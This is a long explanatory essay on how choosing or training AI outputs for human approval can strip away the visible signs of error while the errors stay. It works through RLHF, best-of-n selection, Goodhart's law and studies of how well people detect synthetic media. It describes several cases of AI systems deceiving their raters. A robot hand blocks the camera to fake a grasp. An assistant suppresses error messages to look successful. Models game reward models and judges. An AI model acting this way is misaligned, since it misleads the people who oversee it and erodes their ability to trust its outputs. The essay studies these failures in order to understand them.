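# What Selecting AI Outputs to Pass Human Judges Does to Detectable Deception

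## Two ways to pass a human judge

Developers of AI systems often have no rule that separates good outputs from bad ones, so they ask people to judge. They then keep the outputs the judges accept, or train the system to produce more like them. Deleting generated pictures with malformed hands is a small-scale example. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce what human raters prefer, uses human judgment on a very large scale. The practice assumes that an output that passes the judge is more likely to be good, but judges can select only on the features they see.

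OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about joint work with DeepMind, describes a simulated robot hand trained to grasp an object. Every so often, a person watched two short video clips of the robot and picked the one that came closer to the goal, and training favoured whatever the person picked. The robot ended up placing its hand in the camera's line of sight to the object, which looked like a grasp on screen although the hand held nothing. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes from machine learning, adds that the raters saw the scene from a single viewpoint. The anecdote clearly shows what can happen, but it is thin evidence. The blog post has no count of how often the trick worked, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which lays out the method in full, does not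 include the episode.

An output is false if it is wrong or fake, whether or not anyone can tell. The robot's output was false because its hand held nothing. A cue is a visible feature that judges use as a sign of falsity, and the obvious cue here was a gap between the fingers and the object. The robot could remove that gap from the rater's screen in two ways. It could close its fingers on the object, which would fix the flaw itself (correction), or it could move its hand to a spot where the gap does not show, which would remove the sign of the flaw but leave the flaw in place (cue loss). The rater sees the same picture either way and rewards both equally. Cue loss was probably also easier to learn, since grasping takes fine motor control and blocking a camera takes one well-chosen position.

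OpenAI fixed this by drawing thick white lines in the scene so that raters could judge depth. Raters could then see when the hand was only hovering in front of the object, so only a real grasp would pass.

The robot need not have had a model of the rater, let alone a plan to deceive. Here, "deception" means outputs that mislead, whether or not the system that made them intends it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar notion, based on an earlier definition of deception as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of something other than truth. Other researchers include intention in the definition. The paper studies raters who see only part of what happened. In its main example, an AI assistant installs software and the rater reads the log. The assistant can add a command that suppresses error messages, so when the log doesn't mention a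 package, the rater has to guess whether the installation failed and the assistant hid the error, or the assistant never tried to install it. If the rater thinks hiding is unlikely, the silent log looks better than an honest error message, and training favours hiding. If the rater is suspicious enough of silence, that incentive disappears. In simulations, the switch between these two outcomes happened exactly where the paper's theory predicted.

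Lang and colleagues also prove a more general result. If the behaviour that looks best to such a rater is not in fact the best, then compared with the truly best behaviour, it must make the rater overestimate it more ("deceptive inflation"), sacrifice real performance to stop the rater underestimating it ("overjustification"), or both. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a fixed view of each situation. It allows for a system that wastes effort on showing its work and misleads nobody, so a gap between looking good and being good is not always deception.

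### From discarding to training

The weakest form of selection by a judge is to discard whatever the judge flags. The remaining outputs are ones the generator would have produced anyway, but in different proportions. If the judge accepts half of all outputs, no particular output can become more than twice as common as it was before.

Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs from a model and keeps the one the judge scores highest. The model itself doesn't change. An output that the model produces with probability p is selected with probability at most n times p, because it must be among the n draws to be chosen. Lambert (2025) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques, which use more computing to get a better answer.

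Training on the answers that passed is the strongest form of selection because it changes the model itself. In the simplest version, which Lambert calls rejection sampling, developers draw perhaps 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, score them, and fine-tune the model on the best. In the next round, the model's answers are already more likely to pass. Reinforcement learning does something similar through many small updates.

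The usual measure of how far each method moves from its starting point is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between an output's new probability and its old one. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Discarding half of all outputs gives a divergence of log 2, or about 0.7 nats. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) puts n = 1,000 at about 6 nats and n = 60,000 at about 10, so sixty times as many draws add only about four nats. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the model the previous update produced, and the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps if nothing restrains it.

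These distances don't show which method is stronger, though. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moves the model much further in KL than best-of-n does for the same improvement, and they warn against using KL to compare the two. A better reason to rank training as stronger is that best-of-n limits how much more often an output can appear. An output that the starting model produces once in a million tries will appear at most 16 times in a million under best-of-16, whereas training can make it the normal output. The robot began by moving at random, so its hand would seldom have been exactly on the line between the camera and the object, but by the end of training it was reliably there.

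### How RLHF works

RLHF is now one of several stages in training a language model. Lambert places it alongside fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the result, as it can for many problems in mathematics and code. Developers use human preferences where no such program exists. RLHF has three steps, which developers can repeat.

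First, people compare outputs. The raters in Christiano and colleagues' experiments watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and spent three to five seconds on each pair. Their instructions were to decide only on events they saw in the clip. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the method to language in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Their raters read two summaries of a Reddit post and chose the better one.

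Next, developers fit a reward model, which predicts the raters' choices and takes their place during training. It assigns a number r(x, y) to each output y for a prompt x. The predicted probability that a rater prefers output A to output B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B))).

Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen by a rater, and an output that leads by two points has an 88% chance. Fitting adjusts the model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

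Finally, developers train the language model to score highly. Stiennon and colleagues used the reward

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the model it started from, and β sets the price of moving away. The subtracted term is the KL penalty. It keeps the model from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps outputs close to those the reward model saw when developers fitted it. Without it, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts the standard worry, the model may exploit the reward model's errors.

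The KL penalty discourages movement away from the starting model, whether that movement is towards truth or away from it. A small, targeted change can matter a great deal while adding little to the penalty. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty acted much like stopping the training early and did not measurably improve quality at a given distance from the starting model, though they caution that the result may depend on their settings.

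### Truth, approval and score

None of those three steps checks whether an output is true. Raters approve or reject outputs, and the reward model predicts their approval. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) use separate symbols for correctness (R*), the rater's verdict (R-human) and the reward used in training (R-train). Any one of these can change while the other two stay the same.

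Outputs can score well on a reward model without winning human approval. Stiennon and colleagues optimised summarisers against one reward model to increasing degrees and asked people to rate the results. Light training improved the summaries, but with heavier training raters judged them worse while the predicted preference stayed high. Eventually the score was anti-correlated with what people preferred. Gao and colleagues measured the same rise and fall using a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how the turning point depends on the number of comparisons used to train the reward model.

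An experiment on the video game Pong isolates this gap. Christiano and colleagues gathered all their comparisons at the start of training and took the answers from the game's true reward, so the data contained no human error. The resulting player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same volley endlessly. The fault lay entirely in the reward model, which had captured only part of the goal. Collecting new comparisons during training is the natural fix, because any rater who watches such a volley can mark it down.

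Human approval can also diverge from the truth, and new comparisons do not help when it does. More ratings of the robot hand from the same camera would only have taught the reward model more precisely what a convincing fake grasp looks like. Christiano and colleagues ran into a harmless version of this problem. Their standard robotics tasks penalised large torques in the joints. They removed the penalty because a person watching a video cannot see torque and so cannot have preferences about it.

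Cue loss belongs to this second gap. This affects how to interpret experiments on over-optimisation, including those of Gao and colleagues. Their gold model stands in for the human rater, so a falling gold score means that the rater likes the outputs less. It gives no evidence about outputs that the rater likes but shouldn't.

### Measuring a judge

We can tell whether people are losing the ability to spot false outputs only if we also count their verdicts on true ones. For example, three imaginary judges each see 100 false outputs and 100 true ones.

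| Judge | False, flagged | False, accepted | True, flagged | True, accepted | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 80 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 1.7 |
| Lenient | 50 | 50 | 5 | 95 | 1.6 |
| Reversed | 30 | 70 | 40 | 60 | −0.3 |

The detection rate is the share of false outputs that a judge flags, and the miss rate is the share that the judge accepts, so the two always add up to 100%. The false alarm rate is the share of true outputs that the judge flags. The even-handed judge has a detection rate of 80%, a miss rate of 20%, and a false alarm rate of 20%.

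Sensitivity, written d', combines the detection rate and the false alarm rate into one number for how well the judge separates false from true:

d' = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate).

The function z converts a proportion to a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) = 0, z(0.8) = 0.84 and z(0.2) = −0.84. For the even-handed judge, d' = 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68. A judge who guesses flags true and false outputs at the same rate, so d' is zero. The formula assumes that the judge's impression of an output's "wrongness" follows a bell curve, with the same spread for true and false outputs, and that the judge flags any output for which this impression exceeds a personal limit.

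That limit is the judge's leaning, or response bias. The lenient judge flags only what looks badly wrong. Half the false outputs get through, against a fifth for the even-handed judge, and yet d' is almost the same: 0 − (−1.64) = 1.64. The lenient judge sees nearly as much and objects less. Percent correct hides this, since it drops from 80% to 72.5%. Nichols, Rathgeb and colleagues (2022), in *Psychophysical Evaluation of Human Performance in Detecting Digital Face Image Manipulations*, give this as the reason why researchers generally prefer d' to percent correct when a judge answers yes or no to one item at a time. (Some perception studies report a detection threshold instead, the viewing time or size of flaw at which judges reach a set accuracy.)

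A rising miss rate can mean that the outputs contain fewer cues to deception or that the judges have become more willing to accept everything. Telling which requires the false alarm rate as well.

The third judge accepts 70% of the false outputs and 60% of the true ones. Accepting false outputs more often than true ones is called reversal, and it makes d' negative. Losing cues cannot cause reversal by itself, because a judge with no cues would be guessing and d' would be zero. For d' to fall below zero, false outputs must have more of what judges take for signs of truth than true ones do, as when wrong answers sound confident and right ones sound hesitant.

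The term "false positive" can be confusing because studies use it differently. In research on fakes, a "positive" is usually a report that something is fake, so a false positive is a real item wrongly flagged. Wen and colleagues, whose experiment with language models and human raters is the most disputed in this area, use "positive" to mean a verdict of "correct". Their "human false positive rate" is therefore the share of wrong outputs that people accept, which is the miss rate as defined above.

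### Two questions that can be measured

The general worry about selecting for human approval splits into two questions: whether selection lowers the judges' sensitivity, and whether it also lowers falsity.

Measuring the judge's sensitivity requires verdicts on both true and false outputs, before and after selection. Determining whether the outputs are false requires a held-out check, meaning a test of truth that isn't used to choose or train them, because the judge's approval isn't independent evidence of truth when outputs were selected for that approval. In the robot example, a second camera would have been enough for this check.

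The judges are getting correction if falsity falls while sensitivity holds steady, and cue loss if sensitivity falls while falsity holds steady. Both can also fall together, even without training. Suppose the even-handed judge throws out every flagged output. Of the 200 outputs, 100 remain, and 20 of those are false. Falsity has dropped from a half to a fifth, and sensitivity has dropped too, because the 20 false outputs left are the ones in which this judge found nothing wrong.

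## The arithmetic of selection: when falsity falls and when only its signs do

Discarding flagged outputs lowers the share of false outputs only to the extent that the cues distinguish false outputs from true ones. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, 300 of them false. A cue appears in 60% of the false outputs and 10% of the true ones, and the judge discards every output that carries it. These numbers, like those in the later example on unanswerable questions, are hypothetical.

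| | False | True | Share false | Share with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 300 | 700 | 30% | 25% |
| Discarded | 180 | 70 | 72% | 100% |
| Kept | 120 | 630 | 16% | 0% |

Selection lowers the share of false outputs from 30% to 16% and the flagged share from 25% to zero. Anyone who tracked only the flags would think the problem solved, although 120 false outputs remain. A second round with the same judge changes nothing because no remaining output carries the cue, so reducing falsity further requires a judge who knows a different cue. A judge who sometimes misses the cue would need several rounds, but would also end at 16%.

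The same limit applies when programmers use automatic tests to select working code. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had language models write many solutions to standard programming exercises. They kept the solutions that passed each exercise's original tests, then ran those through a much longer set of hidden tests. Drawing more solutions cannot lower the chance that a passing one is wrong, so accuracy has a ceiling that more computing cannot raise. Weaker models had lower ceilings, and some could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited draws. If the original tests had also been used to measure accuracy, every solution that passed them would have counted as correct.

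Over a mixed set of exercises, solutions that passed on later attempts were more likely to be wrong, because the models solved the easy exercises within a few tries and the later passes came mostly from hard ones. If the penalty for a wrong solution is four times the reward for a right one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that analysis. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that the gap between automatic and manual grading persisted at every number of samples, and that false positives were more common on harder benchmarks.

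### The Price equation

George Price devised an equation to describe natural selection, and it works for any process that keeps some things and drops others. Let z be some trait of an output and w the number of copies it leaves in the next batch. With a bar for an average and Δ for a change, the average trait changes by

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄.

The covariance term is the effect of selection, in which some outputs leave more copies than others. The other term covers everything else, in particular copies that differ from their originals, which *Price's equation made clear* groups under "transmission". *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) derives many machine learning update rules from the same split.

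For the 1,000 outputs, z is 1 for a false output and 0 for a true one, and w is 1 for a kept output and 0 for a discarded one. Discarding doesn't alter any output, so the transmission term is zero. Outputs that are both false and kept make up 0.12 of the batch, the average of w is 0.75 and the average of z is 0.30. The covariance is therefore 0.12 − 0.75 × 0.30 = −0.105. Dividing by 0.75 gives −0.14, which is the drop in the share of false outputs from 30% to 16%.

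The same calculation for the cue gives a change of −0.25, which eliminates the cue's entire original share. The judge selects directly against the cue and affects falsity only through its association with the cue.

When both falsity and survival are yes-or-no matters, the covariance breaks down further:

Cov(w, z) = z̄ (1 − z̄) × (false alarm rate − detection rate).

In the example, this is 0.30 × 0.70 × (0.10 − 0.60), which again gives −0.105. If a judge flags false outputs more often than true ones, the covariance is negative and falsity falls. Selection then corrects the batch by raising the share of true outputs, though no single output improves. If the judge flags both at the same rate, the covariance is zero and falsity stays the same, as it does among the 750 survivors. If the judge flags true outputs more often, the covariance is positive and falsity rises. The reversed judge described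 earlier, who flags 30% of false outputs and 40% of true ones, would raise falsity in a batch from 50% to 54%.

The covariance therefore has the opposite sign to d', so selection lowers falsity when d' is positive and raises it when d' is negative. We can predict which way one round of selection will move falsity by measuring the judge's sensitivity, but this doesn't tell us what the next round will do. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) notes that the equation in its most abstract form lacks the information to follow several rounds of selection. Each new round requires measuring the covariance again, because selection has changed the population.

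The factor z̄ (1 − z̄) is zero when every output is true or every output is false, so even an excellent judge cannot lower falsity in a batch with no true outputs.

### Choosing the best of n

A judge who discards outputs can reject them all, but a rater in RLHF usually has to pick the better of two answers, even if both are wrong.

Suppose a model cannot answer certain questions correctly, so all of its answers to them are false, and 60% of those answers carry a cue, such as a hesitant tone. The judge sees n candidates and picks one without the cue if there is one. The chosen answer carries the cue only if all n candidates do, which has probability 0.6ⁿ. The table compares this with best-of-n on the earlier mixed batch, where 30% of outputs are false.

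| n | Mixed batch: false | Mixed batch: with cue | Unanswerable: false | Unanswerable: with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 25% | 100% | 60% |
| 2 | 19.5% | 6% | 100% | 36% |
| 4 | 16.2% | 0.4% | 100% | 13% |
| 16 | 16.0% | about 0% | 100% | 0.03% |

On the mixed batch, selection achieves most of its reduction in false answers by n = 4 and then stops helping. On the unanswerable questions, it doesn't reduce false answers at any n, and the judge's detection rate falls from 60% to almost zero. The judge's preferences would still suggest progress on these questions, because it would choose the best-of-16 answer over a fresh single draw about 80% of the time. It would prefer the selected answer outright in 60% of comparisons and choose it in half of the other 40%, where neither answer has the cue.

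A cap on KL divergence would not prevent this. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that the usual formula for best-of-n, log n − (n − 1)/n, is an upper bound on the divergence. It is close to exact when the model is unlikely to draw the same output twice, but it can be far too high when many outputs tie. In their simplest case, the model has two equally likely outputs and the judge prefers one. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.7 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

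Much the same arithmetic applies to the unanswerable questions. At n = 16 the formula gives 1.8 nats. If the judge breaks ties at random, the true figure is about 0.9 and cannot exceed log(1/0.4), or 0.92, because 40% of the model's answers lacked the cue before selection. Selection can therefore remove the cue almost completely while staying below one nat. By comparison, Gao and colleagues' best-of-1,000 runs reached about six nats.

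### What training adds

Discarding and best-of-n choose among outputs the model already produces. Training also makes new ones, so the transmission term in the Price equation is no longer zero. The equation does not determine whether that term is positive or negative. A new output may pass because it is right or because it is wrong in a way the judge has not learned to spot.

Camouflage experiments combine selection with new variants in a case where the flaw, the presence of the prey, cannot go away and only its visibility can change. Hancock and Troscianko (2022) built *CamoEvo*, software that breeds artificial prey patterns from the ones that predators fail to find. Within 10 to 30 generations, the patterns were significantly harder to detect. *Adapting genetic algorithms for artificial evolution of visual patterns under selection*, a follow-up with wild birds and human volunteers, reports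 a weak and inconsistent trend in the field, and with some volunteers as predators the prey grew more conspicuous. Selection tends to remove the cues that reveal a flaw, but a noisy judge or a poor supply of variants can prevent this.

When a model can earn approval either by being right or by looking right, selection tends to favour whichever requires less change to the model. *RL's Razor* (2025), a study of why reinforcement learning makes models forget less than other training does, offers some formal support. It shows that policy gradient, a standard form of reinforcement learning, settles under certain regularity conditions on whichever of the best-scoring models is closest in KL divergence to the starting one. The method samples outputs the model is already likely to produce and shifts probability towards those that score well.

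Suppose that on a hard question the starting model gives a right answer once in 1,000 tries and a wrong answer that looks right once in ten, and that the judge accepts both and nothing else. A model that gave only right answers would be log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, from the starting model, while one that gave only convincing wrong answers would be log 10, or 2.3 nats, from it. The nearest model that always passes keeps the two kinds of answer in their original proportion of 1 to 100, so about 99% of its answers are wrong. Its accuracy depends on how often the starting model's convincing answers are right. On an easy question, where most of them are, the nearest model that always passes gives mostly right answers.

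This makes the KL penalty a weaker safeguard than it may seem. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that with a pass-or-fail reward and no penalty, the training objective does not depend on the starting model. Right answers and convincing wrong ones score equally under that objective. Adding the penalty favours whichever the starting model produced more often, which on hard questions may well be the convincing wrong ones.

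Two recent results fit this picture. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a run on questions about charts in which the reward depended only on the format of the answer. The reward rose 4.7-fold, but accuracy rose only 1.1-fold. Accuracy gained per unit of reward was 0.17, compared with 0.72 to 0.77 when the reward also depended on the answer itself. Changing a prompt can have the same effect as changing a model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes an automatic prompt search in which one revision raised the measured quality of a system's explanations from 23% to 80%. The revised prompt did this by mimicking the expected vocabulary, and the system was no more precise at identifying defects. Adding a lie detector to the reward changes how hard it is to score well by reducing falsity or by reducing only its signs, but both remain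 possible.

### Goodhart's law and over-optimisation

The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in 1975, long before RLHF. Writing on monetary policy, he observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The familiar version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin reworded Goodhart's idea and Marilyn Strathern popularised it.

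*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind the law, following David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant:

- Regressional: the measure tracks the goal imperfectly, so selection picks up some noise. A basketball team that drafts on height alone gets tall players, not the best ones.
- Extremal: optimisation goes beyond the range in which measure and goal moved together. Longer answers may be better up to a point, and a model can go far past it.
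- Causal: the measure accompanies the goal without producing it.
- Adversarial: the system being measured manipulates the measure.

Cue loss is mainly causal. Hesitation accompanies error, but taking the hesitation out of an answer does not make it right.

Gao and colleagues gave the law its best-known curves in machine learning. Their "gold" reward model labelled the comparisons used to train smaller reward models, and they then optimised outputs against the smaller ones. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed

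best-of-n: R = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R = d (α − β log d),

where α and β are constants fitted for each method and reward model. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and is back to its starting level at twice that distance. The formula passed a real test: the researchers chose it using runs of up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β and so a later peak. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Using a larger language model hardly changed the distance at which the gold score peaked.

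Noise alone cannot explain the fall. If the score is quality plus independent noise, both following bell curves, then each extra point of score brings

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

extra points of quality on average. With equal variances, half of every gain is real. Quality grows more slowly than the score but never declines. Gao and colleagues therefore put the decline down mainly to the extremal mechanism, as optimised outputs drift away from anything the reward model saw in training.

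The covariance from the Price equation describes the same curve. Quality rises as long as score and quality covary positively among the model's current outputs, peaks when the covariance reaches zero, and falls once it turns negative. A positive correlation at the start therefore doesn't guarantee that quality will keep rising. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with two ordinary outputs, each with a probability of 49%, and a "hack" with a probability of 2%. Reward correlates positively with quality across the three, but the hack has the highest reward because of a spurious component, so hard optimisation moves probability onto it.

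*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies four patterns as selection gets stronger: steady improvement, improvement then decline, decline then improvement, and immediate decline. Errors in a score do harm by favouring particular outputs, so an inaccurate score can be harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives the example of a reward model that overrates every output by the same amount and still ranks them perfectly.

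How extreme those errors can get also matters. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a measure as the goal plus an error. If the error follows a bell curve, the effect is weak. If very large errors are common enough, and the error's tail is thicker than the goal's, the measure and the goal correlate negatively among the top-scoring items. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) applies this to the KL penalty. When errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty can raise true quality to any level. When errors are heavy-tailed, some models get enormous rewards while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model and being no better than it.

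Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found scores consistent with light tails. They also searched for inputs that one of the models would overrate. A model that used the best such input 1% of the time would move more than 13 nats to gain less than 0.03 points of reward. These results are reassuring about extreme scores but much less so about cue loss, because the favourable theorem needs errors that are independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues say this condition seems not to hold in practice. It fails under cue loss because the judge overrates exactly those wrong answers that show no sign of being wrong. Selection still gains nothing on the unanswerable questions, even though they involve no extreme scores.

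In theory, according to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the best achievable gain from optimisation grows as the square root of either the KL divergence allowed or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Optimising beyond what the data supports risks over-optimisation. Because of the logarithm, adding data helps slowly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the range in the experiments, raises the square root of the logarithm by only about 40%. The predicted dependence on data fitted the experiments well, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model used in place of people. Training directly on preferences, without a reward model, doesn't avoid the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, and that correcting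 for answer length did not eliminate the decline.

The pattern also appears when the judge is a capable language model with a written list of criteria. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained models on medical questions against a weaker AI judge and had a stronger one grade the same answers every 20 steps. Both scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%. It then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak. Dropping a random half of the criteria at each step, so that no single shortcut always raised the score, reduced that fall to 16.4 points. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger judge is not a test of truth, but a fixed bias in it could not make its score fall while the training judge's score rose.

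Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed, slightly wrong objective ends in catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour is safe. Under the same conditions, limiting capability by the right amount gives good results, much as stopping optimization at the peak does in Gao and colleagues' curves.

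Fresh comparisons help with this kind of over-optimisation. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting training into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds βd log k to the final gold score. This recovers the rater's approval, which is useful only to the extent that the rater can see what happened.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Lang and colleagues' result on raters with a limited view assumes unlimited comparisons and a fixed view of each situation. It also assumes that the rater's choices follow the formula RLHF uses to fit reward models, but with believed value in place of true value. Under these assumptions, training maximises how good the behaviour looks on average, J_obs, rather than how good it is, J.

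Two errors are possible. The overestimation error, E⁺, is the amount by which the rater's estimate exceeds the true value, and it is zero if the estimate is too low. The underestimation error, E⁻, is the reverse. Lang and colleagues compare the behaviour that looks best with the behaviour that is best, and use these errors to define their two failures exactly:

- Deceptive inflation: average E⁺ is higher, and so is J_obs.
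- Overjustification: average E⁻ is lower, and so is J.

At least one of deceptive inflation and overjustification must occur if the behaviour that looks best really differs from the one that is best. Apparent value minus true value equals E⁺ − E⁻. The behaviour that looks best has more apparent value and less true value than the one that is best, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. Either its E⁺ is higher, which is deceptive inflation because its apparent value is also higher, or its E⁻ is lower, which is overjustification because its true value is also lower.

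The assistant that hides its error messages, described earlier, is a case of deceptive inflation. In the matching example of overjustification, an assistant installs software whose installer prints nothing when it succeeds. The assistant can switch on a detailed log, which the rater would rather not read. If the rater suspects that silence means the assistant skipped the job, training favours the detailed log. The rater then correctly believes that the installation succeeded, but is worse off for having to read the log. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done and leaves no time to plan next week's.

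The theorem doesn't cover the unanswerable questions as they stand, because all the answers are equally worthless and the one that looks best is therefore also among the best. It applies if the model can also say "I don't know" and that response is truly better than a wrong answer but looks worse to the rater. A confident wrong answer that is selected over "I don't know" is then deceptive inflation.

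If developers knew exactly how the rater forms beliefs, they could build that into the reward model to try to correct for what the rater cannot see. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations where ordinary RLHF had failed, and it found the best behaviour in three, once by luck. It failed in a version of the hidden-error case, where a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors, so no amount of feedback can show how the rater values those two outcomes separately. Apparent and true value always agree in one setting, where the rater already knows precisely how the system behaves and reasons perfectly from that knowledge, but Lang and colleagues call it unrealistic. The follow-up *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops the idea of modelling raters' beliefs but says that nobody can do this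 precisely, since there is not even an explicit list of the features that people attend to.

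## How well people detect synthetic media, and what remains when they cannot

Whether selection reduces falsity depends on the judge's sensitivity, which researchers have measured most often with synthetic faces, pictures, voices and text. In these studies, an item is false if a machine made it. The researchers know where every item came from, so they always have a held-out check. A synthetic face is still false after it loses the cues that let people detect it.

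### Measuring a threshold

*HYPE* (Zhou, Gordon and colleagues, 2019) measures how hard a fake is to spot by finding how long people must look at it, using a method called an adaptive staircase. The first image appears for half a second. After each image, four distorted images follow in quick succession to stop the eye from holding on to it. The evaluator answers "real" or "fake" and immediately learns whether the answer was right. Correct answers shorten later exposures and errors lengthen them, within a range of 100 to 1,000 milliseconds. A run lasts 150 images, half of them fake, and the most frequent exposure time counts as the threshold. Each evaluator does three runs, and the final score is the average.

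A staircase's step sizes determine the accuracy at which it settles. Suppose an error lengthens the exposure by three units and a correct answer shortens it by one. If p is the share of correct answers, the exposure stops drifting when 3(1 − p) = p, which gives p = 75%. Zhou and colleagues aimed for 75%, halfway between guessing and perfect accuracy.

A cheaper version had no time limit and showed each evaluator 50 real and 50 fake images. The generators were all generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images and a second tries to tell them from real ones. The results for faces are now out of date, but they show how the measures relate. The d' values are calculated from the two error rates.

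| Generator and image width | Time threshold | Fakes accepted | Real faces flagged | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGAN-GP, 64 pixels | about 100 ms | 1.7% | 5.9% | 3.7 |
| BEGAN, 64 pixels | about 100 ms | 6.2% | 13.8% | 2.6 |
| ProGAN, 64 pixels | 364 ms | 46.2% | 34.4% | 0.5 |
| StyleGAN, 64 pixels | 439 ms | 62.2% | 39.3% | 0.0 |
| StyleGAN, 1,024 pixels, full range | 241 ms | 18.5% | 19.5% | 1.8 |
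| StyleGAN, 1,024 pixels, truncated | 363 ms | 28.4% | 26.8% | 1.2 |

As the fakes improved, evaluators also made more mistakes about real faces. With nothing obvious to look for, they started to doubt everything.

The two StyleGAN rows at 1,024 pixels differ only in how the researchers drew samples. "Truncated" sampling keeps the faces close to the model's average face, which makes them less varied. This lowered d' from 1.8 to 1.2 without any human judge selecting the faces. Image size also matters, because larger images have more detail that can go wrong. People could not tell StyleGAN's faces from real ones at 64 pixels, but they did fairly well at 1,024.

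If evaluators were guessing about the small StyleGAN faces even with unlimited time, no exposure time should have brought them to 75% accuracy, yet the staircase settled at 439 milliseconds. Different people did the two tasks, and the timed group may have learned from the feedback they got on 450 images. The staircase may also have settled there for reasons unrelated to what people could see. A time threshold is useful for ranking generators, but it doesn't prove that people can tell real images from generated ones given that much time.

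Researchers can also express a detection threshold as the size of a flaw. Nichols and colleagues showed 227 people photographs of faces that software had swapped, blended or retouched. They used a face recognition program to score how far each altered photo was from its original, mixed large and small changes in random order, and fitted a curve relating accuracy to that distance. The curve gave a threshold of 0.49 on the program's scale. The fit was loose, partly because large changes aren't always easy to see. A face swap can replace nearly all of a face and leave few visible faults, and a viewer who has never met the person has nothing to compare it with.

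In the same experiment, accuracy depended on the task. People were right 75% of the time when they picked the altered photo from a pair shown side by side, and 63% of the time when they saw two reference photos and then classified a third. Sensitivity was almost the same, with a d' of 1.07 for the pairs and 1.02 for the single photos. The d' formula for pairs divides by √2 because comparing two images provides more information. Percentages from studies with different tasks are therefore not directly comparable.

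### Accuracy by medium

*As good as chance*, a meta-analysis from 2024, pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants.

| Medium | Accuracy | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | 62.1% | 38.2–83.2% |
| Video | 57.3% | 47.8–66.6% |
| Images | 53.2% | 42.1–64.6% |
| Text | 52.0% | 37.4–65.9% |
| All | 55.5% | 48.9–62.1% |

Every interval includes 50%, which explains the title. But Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, pooled 36 studies of still faces, got an average of 56.1%, and concluded that people do better than chance. The two estimates are less than a point apart, and both are consistent with a small but real ability. The analyses differ in how precisely they could estimate the average. Both averages also combine very different results. Stockner and colleagues found large variation between studies, so 56% is a poor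 prediction for any particular generator.

Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 and judged them too different to pool. Of 34 accuracy estimates, eight were clearly above 50% and one was clearly below. The eight were all three estimates for voices, three of the seven for images, and two of the 24 for text.

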